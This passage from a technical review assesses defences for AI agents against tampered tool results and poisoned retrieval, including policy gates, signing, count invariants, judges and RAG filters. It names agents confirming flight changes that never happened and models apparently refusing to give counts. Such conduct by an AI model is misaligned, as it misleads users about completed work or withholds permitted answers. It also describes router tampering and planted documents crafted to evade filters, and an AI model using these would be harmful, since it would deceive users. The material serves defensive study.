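Signatures require cooperation from the source, and attestation requires it from the router's operator. Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can install alone. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved addresses or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky command patterns. An append-only log records requests, replies and a hash of each raw reply.

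Crosley gives the results, which come from artificial test data rather than real traffic:

| Defence | Rewritten commands | Swapped packages | Tampering under certain conditions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

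The gate scored perfectly only against attackers who didn't know about it. It missed every attack in a second test, where the attacker put the malicious file at an approved address or had a harmless-looking command run a script already on the machine. The first test also suited the gate because it looks for downloads and installations. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, neither an approval list nor review by a separate language model gave robust protection against calls that a router had inserted.

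A false-alarm rate of 6.7% is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one tool call in 1,000 were a rewritten command, anomaly screening would raise about 67 false alarms for every 1,000 calls and catch the one attack 89% of the time, so only about one alarm in 76 would be real. When Liu and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%, the screening caught 43.5% of rewritten commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

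Luo, Zhang and colleagues also report poor results for software that inspects content, with a detection rate of only 30% on coding tasks. They think such software looks for suspicious text when what matters is who wrote it.

The gate and the screening check commands on their way to the harness. Neither would flag a catalogue query for mouse samples, because it is an approved call with ordinary arguments, and neither would check a count that the router changes on its way to the model. The log could help afterwards if someone compared its count of 60 with the 20 in the agent's report.

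### What MCP and the model companies support

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) improved login protection. A client must now check the authorisation server's name when a reply includes it, and must not reuse one server's credentials with another. These rules govern who may call a tool, but the published list of changes doesn't include a signature on tool results.

In the new version, results that list tools or return resources such as files must also include how long a client may keep them and whether a shared cache may store them. Ordinary tool results are exempt, so an agent that reads a count of samples still may not know how old the count is.

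Others have proposed ways to add signatures. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) describes an outer layer for MCP with signed messages, signed tool definitions and protection against resent messages. Its second version, from August 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that isn't yet a standard. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), also a draft, includes message signing and detection of changed tool descriptions. Signing is further along in at least one related protocol, UCP, whose *Message Signatures* specifies how to sign messages to protect against impersonation, tampering and resending.

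Another project, cMCP, checks tool calls inside an enclave and produces signed records of them. According to Siddique, a record shows which tools an agent called and whether a policy allowed each call, but does not yet cover the tool server's reply. An institute could use the record to prove that its agent had queried the catalogue, but not that the catalogue had returned 60.

The main model companies apparently don't sign tool calls either. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that did so in April 2026, and Luo, Zhang and colleagues reported the same in May. In the October revision of his article, Crosley still wrote that providers had yet to introduce signed replies. These reports come from outside researchers and a commentator, who could have missed a company adding signatures. Liu and colleagues recommend a signed reply that covers the model's name, the tool's name and arguments,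 the reason the model stopped, and a nonce from the client.

### Genuine signatures on wrong answers

A source can sign a false answer as easily as a true one. If an attacker takes over the catalogue's server and its signing key, the false count of 20 will carry a valid signature. If staff enter five liver samples as kidney, the resulting count of 55 will also carry one. *RAILS* (2026), which proposes a system for settling transactions between agents, makes the same distinction for records of tool calls, which can be authentic in every detail even when the agent hasn't completed the task it was paid for.

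A result also passes these checks when the catalogue ignores a filter. Suppose the agent misnames the liver filter, so the catalogue ignores it and counts all 150 human samples. The certificate belongs to the catalogue, and the tool's description is the approved one. The request hash is correct because the catalogue did receive the misnamed filter. The nonce is new, nobody has changed the number, and an attested router delivers it intact. The harness now has proof that the catalogue returned 150 for a request for human liver samples.

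*AEX* has an optional field that comes close to exposing this mistake. A service can use it to sign a hash of the request it carried out, in addition to a hash of the request it received. If the catalogue did this, the two hashes would differ because the second would leave out the liver filter. But the hashes can also differ for harmless reasons, such as when a service fills in a default value. The catalogue's programmers would also have to compute the second hash from the filters their database applied. If they computed it from the request as it arrived, the catalogue would wrongly attest that it had counted only liver samples, and the 150 would still pass.

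## Which checks expose a wrong tool result?

To find out whether 150 is the number of human liver samples, the harness has to test the answer itself. It can examine the result alone, send related queries to the same service, query another service, or send test calls whose answers it already knows.

### Format checks

A format check compares a result with a schema. For the tissue catalogue, the schema could require a `total_count` field with a whole number between 0 and 400. The check would then reject an error page, a missing field or a negative count.

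In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) describe an incident in which an agent mistook a stored error page for content and wrote a confident but invented analysis from it. People reading the output were the first to notice 70% of the silent failures in that system.

But 20, 90 and 150 are all whole numbers between 0 and 400, so they pass the check, as does the correct value, 60. A tighter range wouldn't help unless someone already knew roughly what the answer should be. Dip and colleagues conclude that no check on the response alone can reveal this kind of fault, and that the harness has to send more queries.

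### Invariants for counts

An invariant is a relation between results that must hold whenever the tool works correctly. Software testers call it a metamorphic relation, and use it when they don't know the right answer to any single query. For counts with two conditions, A and B:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Every human sample either comes from a liver or doesn't, so the liver and non-liver counts must add up to the total number of human samples. The harness can send the two extra queries without involving the model. The table shows the check applied to the catalogue, which has 150 human samples.

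| What happened | Human, liver | Human, not liver | Sum | All human | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 | 150 | Passes |
| Server ignored the liver filter | 150 | 150 | 300 | 150 | Fails |
| Another client's answer arrived once | 90 | 90 | 180 | 150 | Fails |
| Someone changed only the first count | 20 | 90 | 110 | 150 | Fails |
| Staff entered five liver samples as kidney | 55 | 95 | 150 | 150 | Passes |

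The check can catch the error without identifying its cause. But it would miss any change a router made to the count afterwards, unless the harness also compared the agent's final answer with the verified count.

One test isn't always enough. Suppose the catalogue has 400 samples, 100 of them liver, and the server applies the tissue filter but ignores the species filter. A request for human liver samples then returns 100, a request for human samples that aren't liver returns 300, and a request for all human samples returns 400. The first two counts add up to the third, so the check passes even though the results are wrong. The harness has to test the species condition too. It gets 100 for human liver samples and 100 for liver samples that aren't human, which add up to 200, but a request for all liver samples returns only 100.

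Testing every condition takes two extra queries per condition. Dip and colleagues measured how much this helps on 36 counting tasks with two or three conditions and six types of fault.

| Conditions tested | Extra queries per faulty result | Faulty results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Last one only | 2.0 | 88.0% |
| Two at random | 4.0 | 94.4% |
| All | 5.2 | 97.2% |
| All, but stop at the first failure | 2.3 | 97.2% |

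None of these versions raised an alarm when the server worked properly. The remaining 2.8% did no harm, because the server had ignored a filter that made no difference to the count.

The researchers had designed the check with these faults in mind, so they wrote six more afterwards as a fairer test. With the new faults, the catalogue returned 132 wrong counts and 84 right ones. The check flagged 79 of the wrong counts (60%), but also 43 of the right ones. Most of the missed errors came from a server that matched word stems instead of exact terms. It did this for both a term and its negation, so its counts still added up. The flags on right counts came from servers that answered the original query correctly but failed on one of the extra ones.

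Missing data can cause false alarms even when the server works. If ten human samples have no recorded tissue, many databases leave them out of both "liver" and "not liver". The catalogue would then return 60 and 80, which add up to 140 instead of 150. *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) describes a bug-finding method for databases that adds a third query for records with no value, which would return the missing ten here. Dip and colleagues didn't use the third query, and their two-part version held on all 25 queries they tried on live services, which is a small sample.

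Live data can also change between queries. Li and colleagues saw one service return 3,216,043 records and then, two calls later, 3,216,042. An exact comparison would have flagged this difference, so they sent each basic query twice and allowed for the variation they saw.

### Lists, pages, writes and parameters

Other requests have invariants of their own. The table shows those that Dip and colleagues list.

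| Request | What must hold | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered list | Every record meets the filters, none appears twice, and their number matches the reported total | Yes |
| Query with one filter | A different filter value changes the result | Yes |
| Request to a documented service | Every parameter is in the published list | Yes |
| Several pages of results | The pages don't overlap | No |
| Range or sorted results | The results lie within the range and in the right order | No |
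| Write | A later read returns the change | No |

A list is easier to check than a count because the harness can inspect the records. If the agent asks for human liver samples and the list contains a mouse sample, the result is wrong. Inspecting the returned records can't reveal one that the server left out, but comparing their number with the reported total might, if the server computes that total separately. Checking pages for overlap can also miss an omitted record, because pages can skip a record without overlapping.

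The check on writes would have exposed most of the flight changes that airline agents confirmed although they never happened.

Checking parameter names against the published list catches a misnamed filter before the call is made, so the service can't silently ignore it. When Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs, 89.8% of answers were wrong. With the parameter check alone, 21.0% were wrong and 70.8% were correct. Changing the filter's value to see whether the count changed reduced wrong answers further, to 17.8%, but only 25.7% were correct. The parameter check probably produced more correct answers because it gives the agent the permitted names it needs to repair its request, while the value check shows only that the filter had no effect.

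Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in error messages. All 113 rejections from the intermediary's schema check identified the faulty parameter and its permitted values, while all 14 from the vendors contained only a general notice of invalid input.

A developer can't assume that an intermediary makes this check. Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five services through the same intermediary. Four services returned normal results, and one request produced an error.

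The parameter check also misses two kinds of error. It doesn't cover filters written inside a search string, where several research databases put them, and it accepts a valid parameter name with an invalid value. With only the parameter check in place, every answer was wrong when the iNaturalist documentation gave the wrong date format.

Changing the filter's value covers some of these cases. It exposed 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that real services had ignored. Dip and colleagues caught all 15 typos in a filter's value by using either this check or the count invariant, depending on the service. But in the test with the wrong date format, four wrong answers went undetected because iNaturalist's total changed slightly between the two queries, so the ignored filter appeared to work.

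The same method is less reliable when queries return few records. Li and colleagues compared queries with and without a filter to find parameters that a service always ignores. Nine of 19 free-text parameters seemed to have no effect, but only two cases were conclusive, both with more than 246 million records. The other seven queries returned between 2 and 50 records, so few that a working filter might exclude none of them.

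An empty result can also satisfy the count invariant. If a server doesn't recognise "hepatic" as a tissue, it may return 0 hepatic human samples and 150 non-hepatic ones, which add up to the expected 150. Li and colleagues recommend repeating an empty query without the filter, which at least shows whether there are records to search. It doesn't prove that the term was wrong, because the catalogue might hold no samples of that tissue.

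Some requests have no exact invariant. Dip and colleagues classified 84 documented operations from 13 public APIs and found that 61 allowed at least one exact check other than the parameter list. These included all 43 search and list operations, but only 5 of the 16 operations that fetch a record by its identifier.

Invariants also can't show whether the agent sent the right query. The count invariant would have caught 8 of 60 wrong answers that the researchers took from their study of real APIs. In 14 cases, the agent had already dropped one of the conditions, so there was nothing left to test. In the other 38, the agent had written the wrong query, for example by searching for plain words instead of using a field, and the counts added up because the service had answered that query consistently.

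### A service that lies consistently

An attacker who controls the catalogue can return 70 human liver samples and 80 human samples that aren't liver. These add up to 150, so the check passes and the agent reports 70.

Testing the species condition makes the attacker do a little more work. If there are 100 liver samples in all, the attacker must also report 30 non-human samples instead of the real 40. But rather than work out each answer separately, the attacker can copy the catalogue, relabel ten samples, and answer every query from the copy. The copy's counts will all add up, just as they do when staff mislabel five samples by mistake.

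Dip and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which a server inflates every filtered count and adjusts its replies to the extra queries. The full check caught at most 2.8% of the false counts, and testing conditions in a random order did no better. Only a source outside the attacker's control can expose such false counts. Invariants still help against attackers who can change some replies but can't keep them all consistent.

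### Rules learned from correct results

Developers don't have to write every rule by hand. Panthi and Abdelfattah's program collects results from runs without faults and looks for patterns that hold in all of them:

- A field in the result repeats an argument from the call.
- A number is always greater than zero.
- A text field takes only a few values, such as "pending" or "delivered".
- One number is always a fixed multiple of another, plus a constant.
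- One date never comes before another.

Each pattern needs a minimum number of examples, from two for a repeated argument to four for a relation between numbers. The program built 15,041 rules from 400 fault-free tasks in under two seconds, without calling a language model.

In an audit on ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, these rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier detector based only on schemas had flagged 55% of faults and 18% of correct results. ToolMaze is a favourable test, however, because its designers required every silent fault to be detectable by common sense.

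Panthi and Abdelfattah then tried faults modelled on reports from a real system, written by someone who didn't know which patterns the rules covered. Detection fell to about 46%. With one of the two models tested, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a pattern in structured values, but only 6 of 27 that changed something inside plausible text.

A wrong count is harder still. When Dip and colleagues applied learned rules to their catalogue, the rules raised an alarm in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. An alarm was therefore slightly more likely when nothing was wrong. If half of all runs had a fault, the share of alarms that were real would be:

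3.5 / (3.5 + 6.2) ≈ 36%

The rules had little information to check. A rule that counts are always positive accepts both 150 and 60, and would reject a correct count of zero. A result that repeated the call's argument could expose a mouse count sent to the wrong client, but this catalogue returned only the total.

Learned rules can also be wrong because the program saw too few examples. Dip and colleagues estimate that a rule that has held for *n* correct results has a false-alarm rate of 1 / (*n* + 2), which is about 17% after four results and 1% after 98.

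### A judge with and without evidence

A language model might detect an error that fixed rules miss. Dip and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight judge model whose warnings their agents had often ignored. The agents ran on seven open-weight models.

In one version, the judge received the task, the filters and the response, and in the other it also received the results of the extra queries for the count invariant. The harness enforced the verdict in both versions, so an agent could report only a count that the judge had accepted.

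| What the judge saw | Wrong answers with faults | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|
| Task, filters and response | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| The same, plus the extra queries | 6.1% | 81.7% |

Without any judge, 74.0% of answers were wrong, so the judge barely helped until it had the extra queries. With them, the agent gave a wrong count in 6.1% of runs with a fault, but it gave a correct count in only 3.5% and no count in the other 90.4%.

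Once those queries exist, the harness may not need a judge. Ordinary code can compare 300 with 150, and it raised no false alarms in the tests on fault-free results. When the judge was only advisory, it flagged the count as suspect in 13.9% of fault-free runs, even though its input showed that the numbers added up. The researchers first tried a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, but it rejected correct counts too often for a fair comparison.

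Leaving the check to the agent also worked badly. When the researchers told agents to run the extra queries themselves, the seven open-weight models still gave wrong answers in 56.2% of runs with a fault. Three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in only 4.5%, but their accuracy in runs without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. Dip and colleagues suspect these models mostly refused to give a count.

### Asking the same tool again

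*When Tools Lie* distinguishes recomputation, in which an agent repeats a calculation, from a cross-check, in which it uses another method. One agent evaluating 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3 received 88/5 from its tool. It worked out that the answer should be 16, called the tool again and got 16. Another agent asked for the solutions of *x*² − 11*x* + 24 = 0 and received only 8. It knew that a quadratic usually has two solutions, so it factored the expression, found 3 as well, and substituted both numbers into the equation.

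The repeated call confirmed the right answer because the fault had gone away. Dip and colleagues measured what happens when the fault persists. They had the harness send every call twice and use only the second result, starting with ToolMaze.

| How long the fault lasted | Tasks completed, one call | Tasks completed, every call sent twice |
|---|---|---|
| First call only | 39.9% | 60.4% |
| First two calls | 32.5% | 56.0% |
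| Every call | 25.6% | 27.0% |

Repeating calls didn't reduce wrong answers in the study's own catalogue, where faults were permanent. The share of wrong answers was 74.4% with the repeated calls and 74.0% without. Showing agents the results of both calls didn't help either, because the results were the same.

Sending every call twice is also risky when the tool takes an action. On ToolMaze, doing so repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. Repeating calls is safer with tools that only read data.

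### Asking an independent source

A second source can expose a permanent fault. If two catalogues differ on the same samples, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. With three sources, the agent can take the majority answer.

Suppose that each of three sources is wrong 10% of the time and that their errors are independent. For a wrong majority, at least two have to be wrong. The probability of that is:

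3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So a wrong majority occurs at most 2.8% of the time. The actual rate will usually be lower, because the wrong sources must also return the same wrong answer. For example, if only two sources are wrong and one returns 20 while the other returns 150, there is no wrong majority.

The calculation fails if the sources aren't independent. Three websites that copy one inventory will repeat its mistakes, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single website. Partial dependence also removes much of the benefit. Suppose the shared inventory is wrong 5% of the time, and each website adds enough errors of its own to be wrong 10% of the time overall. The majority could then be wrong up to about 5.8% of the time, about twice the rate for independent sources.

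An agent often can't tell whether two sources share an origin. Two search tools may use the same index, two catalogues may take their data from the same hospital, and all the answers may pass through the same router.

Database developers have checked results against second sources for decades. *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020) describes a 1998 tool that ran the same query on several database systems and compared the results, to find bugs that return a wrong answer without a crash. This works only if the systems interpret the query in the same way. Two tissue catalogues may likewise disagree because one counts stored samples and the other counts donors.

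A second agent doesn't necessarily provide independent evidence. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) compares two ways to check an agent that analyses data. In one, a second run gets the same task without seeing the first answer. In the other, it gets the first answer as an untrusted claim and has to check it against the source data, including filters, units and dates. In some of the experiments, later checks can also receive corrupted data, so the second run may repeat the first one's mistake however carefully it works.

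### Test calls with known answers

The harness can also test a route by sending requests with known answers. The institute might use the number of samples it registered in 2020, which shouldn't change. If a test call returns a different number, other results from the same route may also be wrong.

If someone alters a share *p* of all calls at random, the probability that *n* test calls include at least one altered result is:

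1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 95%. At *p* = 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 test calls to reach the same probability. Even then, a clean set of tests doesn't prove that any particular result is correct.

The formula assumes that test calls are as likely to be altered as real ones. If an attacker changes only queries for human liver samples, 300 or even 3,000 test questions about 2020 registrations will not reveal the change. One of the routers Liu and colleagues found was selective in this way.

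*Trust No Tool* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs harmless and malicious tools with the same interface. The malicious tool does harm only when certain details are present and others are absent, so a few ordinary calls may not distinguish the two.

Test calls are therefore more useful if they resemble the agent's real work. The harness could mix them into normal sessions and use the same tools, wording and types of question. If 2% of test calls met an attacker's condition, running 150 would give about a 95% chance of detection. But an institute that doesn't know the condition can't calculate its chance of detection, and it will rarely know the answers to the questions that matter most.

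### A detector trained on tool-call traffic

Another approach is to train software to recognise attacks from the record of a whole session. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) presents such a detector, which reads the tool calls and results but needs no access to the agent's model.

The main dataset contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which someone had changed the arguments, the results or both. Zavrak measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

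The score depended heavily on how Zavrak divided the sessions between training and testing. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both groups. Because different tasks use different tools, the detector can then learn to recognise tasks instead of attacks. A stricter split tests it only on tasks left out of training. The table shows the results for one type of neural network.

| What the detector used | Random split | New tasks only |
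|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a code for the arguments, and the length of results | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| The text of arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A detector that had looked quite good was not much better than guessing on new tasks without the text. The best detector used the text with a simpler method based on decision trees and scored 0.975 on new tasks. On another dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best score was 0.784.

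Even the 0.975 may be too high. All the attacked sessions in the main dataset came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, whereas the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may have learned to recognise that model's writing style rather than the attacks. Zavrak checked that the tool names and result lengths didn't identify the model, but couldn't rule out that the text did.

False alarms would also be a problem in ordinary use. With its standard settings, the best detector caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of normal ones. If one session in 1,000 were under attack, only about one alarm in 78 would be real. The detector also needs the complete session, so investigators can use it afterwards, but it can't stop an agent from using a false result.

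Small changes to a request were the hardest to detect. In one test, a neural-network detector caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, and 81.8% of those that changed only results. It caught 36.8% of attacks that changed only arguments, such as by swapping one file path for another. Changing a request for human samples to one for mouse samples is an attack of this kind, and both the altered request and the catalogue's reply would look normal.

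## Which checks expose substituted documents?

Document searches rarely have an exact invariant like the one for counts, so defenders have to look for other signs of a false document. They can check a document when someone adds it to the collection, after a search returns it, when the model uses it, or after the model gives a wrong answer. Suppose, as before, that someone plants a notice saying the institute has 20 human liver samples when it has 60.

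### Records of origin

The institute could let only named staff accounts write to its index. It could also store the account that added each document, the date, the source file and a hash of the text. An outsider would then need a stolen account to plant the notice, and anyone who later found the notice could look up what else that account had added.

Xu and colleagues group write controls with the removal of bad documents after an incident. Unusually for a defence, these controls work whatever question the attacker is targeting. In Xu and colleagues' review, 31 of 64 attack papers cover attacks that don't depend on a question or record known in advance, but only two of 56 defence papers address such attacks.

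An institute can't control who writes on the open web. Even in a private index, a record of who added a document doesn't show whether the document is correct.

### A filter that counts words

If the notice gets into the index, a filter can still remove it between the search and the model. FilterRAG, by Edemacu and colleagues, uses the dense mix of question and answer words in texts planted by the PoisonedRAG attack. It works like this:

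1. The search returns several candidate documents.
2. For each one, a small language model answers the question from that document alone.
3. The filter counts how often words from the question and this answer, or words with a similar meaning, occur in the document.
4. It divides the count by the number of different words in the document.
5. It removes the document if the result is 0.2 or more.

For a document *d*, where *w* runs over the matching words:

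Density(*d*) = Σ (occurrences of *w* in *d*) / (number of different words in *d*)

If the planted notice has 25 different words and 15 matching occurrences, its density is 0.6, so the filter removes it. An inventory with 400 different words and 40 matching occurrences has a density of 0.1, so the filter keeps it.

The choice of threshold is a compromise. The table shows results for the MS-MARCO questions with GPT-4.

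| Threshold | Planted share of the texts the model reads | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the filter removes so many genuine texts that accuracy falls by more than 20 points. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the threshold with a trained classifier and adds three features: perplexity, the probability of the small model's answer, and the total number of matching occurrences.

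FilterRAG cut attack success from 82–90% to 3–9% with GPT-4 across three question sets. Accuracy was 1.1 to 3.8 points lower than in a system with no planted texts and no filter. With Llama 3 as the answering model, the gap was 9.5 to 15.8 points. The researchers ran the filter on poisoned searches, so these gaps only roughly indicate how much it would lower accuracy on clean questions.

The test also favoured the filter, because each search returned two planted and two genuine texts and the model then read two. A perfect filter could therefore always supply two genuine texts. When PoisonedRAG's planted texts fill nearly all the search results, a filter has few genuine texts to replace them with.

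### Three filters in sequence

TRIS, by Munir and colleagues, combines three filters that look for different signs:

- **Clustering.** The filter embeds the documents with a different model from the one used in the search, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
- **Overlap.** The filter compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each document and removes documents that nearly repeat it.
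- **Consistency.** A language model answers the question from memory, then judges whether each document contradicts that answer. The filter removes clear contradictions unless the document gives evidence of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the document stays.

The researchers planted five texts per question, and each search returned 50 texts. In the simpler attack, the planted text starts with the question, sometimes lightly reworded. In the harder attack, the attacker optimises the text against the search software. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions.

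| Filters in use | Question repeated | Text optimised for the search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | About 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Overlap | 4% | About 71% |
| Consistency | 68% | About 71% |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and consistency | 11% | 27.8% |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% |

The overlap filter provided nearly all of the defence's protection against the simpler attack and almost none against the harder one. Adding the consistency filter to the other two made the defence worse against the simpler attack, because that filter sometimes removed genuine passages.

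With clustering and overlap, attack success fell from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy under attack rose from 13–33% to 58–76% across the three question sets, compared with 74–82% without an attack. Munir and colleagues call the 58–76% figures "clean accuracy", but they measured them with planted texts in the collection, so the figures don't show how many correct answers the filter would lose on questions that aren't attacked.

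When searches returned only five documents, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time despite the TRIS filter. The researchers attribute this to unreliable clustering with so few documents, but a simpler explanation is that the five planted texts filled all five places. If TRIS removes every document, it passes the original set to the model.

The consistency filter wouldn't help with the tissue count, because the model can't supply that number from its training. In a test on ten questions about events after the model's training, the filter abstained every time and removed no genuine documents. It might also accept the documents in Lu and colleagues' ToxicRAG attack, which contain made-up evidence that the correct answer is out of date. The TRIS experiments didn't include that attack.

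### Answering from each document separately

A system can limit how much any one document affects the answer without identifying which document is false. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the model one document at a time and combines the separate answers. A planted document can then mislead the model only in the answer based on that document.

Suppose a search returns five documents. The model answers 60 from each genuine document and 20 from each planted one, and the system takes the most common answer.

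| Planted documents | Votes for 60 | Votes for 20 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 20 |

Each planted document can push out a genuine one, so it can cost the right answer one vote and give a wrong answer another. Let *v* be the number of votes for the right answer when nobody interferes, and *w* the number for the most common wrong answer. The right answer survives any *m* planted documents if:

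*v* − *w* > 2*m*

With five votes to none, this holds for *m* = 2 but not for *m* = 3.

A proof of this kind, called a certificate, guarantees that for a particular question, no set of up to *m* planted documents can change the answer, whatever the documents contain. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. It assumes that at most *m* planted documents reach the search results and that the model always gives the same answer from the same genuine document. A certificate can't correct mistakes in the genuine documents, so if most of them give last year's count of 52, it only guarantees that planted documents can't change the answer from 52.

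*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes RobustRAG's guarantee as a proof that correct answers remain correct despite a limited number of malicious documents. RobustRAG combines either keywords from the separate answers or the answers themselves as the model generates them, so the exact conditions for its guarantee differ from those for a simple vote.

### When voting fails

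The five-document example assumes that every genuine document contains the answer. In the earlier ranking example, only the human liver inventory did, and the planted notice pushed it out of the top five. The other four documents in the top five, including the guide to ordering samples, contain no count. If each document votes separately, the planted notice casts the only vote, and the agent answers 20.

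The system could require at least three matching votes before it answers. This would block the false 20, but it would also block the correct 60 when nobody had planted anything. Voting can protect an answer only if several genuine documents contain it.

Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten retrieved documents, one of them planted by PoisonedRAG. The attack succeeded on 3% to 13% of MS-MARCO questions and 6% to 18% of Natural Questions, depending on the model. It succeeded on 23% to 34% of questions in HotpotQA, whose questions draw on multiple pages. One planted document can't outvote nine that all give the right answer, so many of the genuine documents probably didn't give it. RobustRAG also lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 16 to 21 points without an attack.

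The rule for combining the answers also makes a large difference. In Munir and colleagues' tests of a simplified RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a majority rule held attack success to 1% but got only 5% of answers right. When they repeated the test on 30 questions, the same rule gave 13.3% attack success and 53.3% correct answers, and they couldn't explain the difference. Another threshold gave 3.3% attack success and 66.7% correct answers.

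An attacker who can write many documents can win a vote among the retrieved documents. Retrieving more documents helps only if the additional ones are genuine and contain the answer.

### How RAGSentinel finds a consensus

RAGSentinel also relies on a majority, but it compares the documents before the answering model reads them. A separate embedding model does the comparison, so the answering model needs to run only once. With ten retrieved documents, the procedure is:

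1. The embedding model processes the question alone, then the question with each document. The difference between the two outputs is the document's shift, a list of numbers that represents its effect.
2. The program keeps the numbers that respond most strongly to the documents and shortens unusually large shifts.
3. It subtracts the average of the ten shifts, to remove what they have in common, such as the topic.
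4. It finds the geometric median of the results.
5. It scores each document by the angle between its shift and the median, and by its average distance from its four nearest neighbours.
6. It removes documents with high scores and gives the model at most five of those that remain, starting with the lowest scores.

The geometric median *c* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the adjusted shifts *z*:

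*c* = argminₓ Σ ‖*x* − *z*ᵢ‖

A few extreme documents move this point much less than they would move an average.

The table shows the results when one of the ten documents came from PoisonedRAG. Each range covers the three question sets.

| Answering model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RAGSentinel | Accuracy lost when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34–60% | 4–9% | 0–5 points |
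| Llama 3.1 8B | 32–51% | 3–6% | 7–15 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34–61% | 6–11% | 2–6 points |

Quan and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is hard to accept for Llama. Averaged over all nine combinations, RAGSentinel cost 6.0 points when there was no attack and gained 17.1 points under attack. If a share *x* of questions is under attack, it increases the number of correct answers only when:

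17.1*x* > 6.0(1 − *x*)

This holds when *x* is above about 26%, a far higher rate than most operators would expect. The filter could still be worthwhile at lower rates, because an answer chosen by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

RAGSentinel's certificate covers which documents reach the model, not the model's answer. It guarantees that the model receives exactly half of the retrieved documents (rounded up), all of them genuine, if planted documents make up less than half of the results, the genuine documents' shifts are close together, and every planted document's shift is far enough from all of the genuine ones. An operator can't check these conditions on a live question without already knowing which documents are planted.

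They are also demanding. Because the program subtracts the average, the ten adjusted shifts add up to zero, so the average of the nine genuine shifts is one ninth as long as the planted shift. The proof requires this average to be more than 1.25 times as long as the greatest distance between any two genuine shifts, so the planted shift must be more than 9 × 1.25 ≈ 11 times as long as that distance. Real search results often include irrelevant pages, so they are unlikely to be this uniform.

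The measured results also show that a majority of genuine documents does not reliably prevent the attack. Averaged over the three question sets, the attack succeeded on 6% of questions when one of the ten documents was planted, 12% with two, 22% with three and 36% with four.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks designed without the defence in mind. An attacker who knows about TRIS can paraphrase the question instead of repeating it. When Munir and colleagues tried this, nearly all the planted texts still ranked in the top 50, and the overlap filter removed almost none of them. With the clustering and overlap filters, the attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions and 44% of HotpotQA questions. Adding the consistency filter reduced the Natural Questions rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The researchers didn't test attackers who also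 know which embedding model the clustering filter uses.

Quan and colleagues simulated three attackers who knew how RAGSentinel works. Each generated 50 candidate texts per question and planted the one most likely to get past a particular step of the defence. These attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions with Mistral 7B, compared with 4% to 9% for the ordinary attack. The similar rates are encouraging, especially since the simulated attackers used the same embedding model as the defence. But they only chose among finished texts. An attacker who could repeatedly query the defender's embedding model while revising a text might do better, and the paper leaves that case open.

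On MS-MARCO, the three attacks succeeded on 7% to 11% of questions against RAGSentinel but only 3% to 4% against RobustRAG, even though the paper also claims that RAGSentinel gave the strongest protection in all these tests.

Edemacu and colleagues didn't test FilterRAG against an attacker who knows about it. They found that it worked much worse when it counted only exact matches, because it missed synonyms.

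### Tracing a wrong answer

When a user reports a wrong answer, the institute needs to find the document that caused it. It could remove one retrieved document at a time and ask again. But if three notices all give the count as 20, removing any one of them may not change the answer.

RAGForensics starts from a reported wrong answer and uses a language model to look for the documents responsible. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, rebuilt it to compare it with their own method, TRACE. On three question sets and three models, the rebuilt version detected 85% to 99% of attacks, taking 5 to 17 seconds per question. These rates don't show how often it identified the right document or flagged a genuine one.

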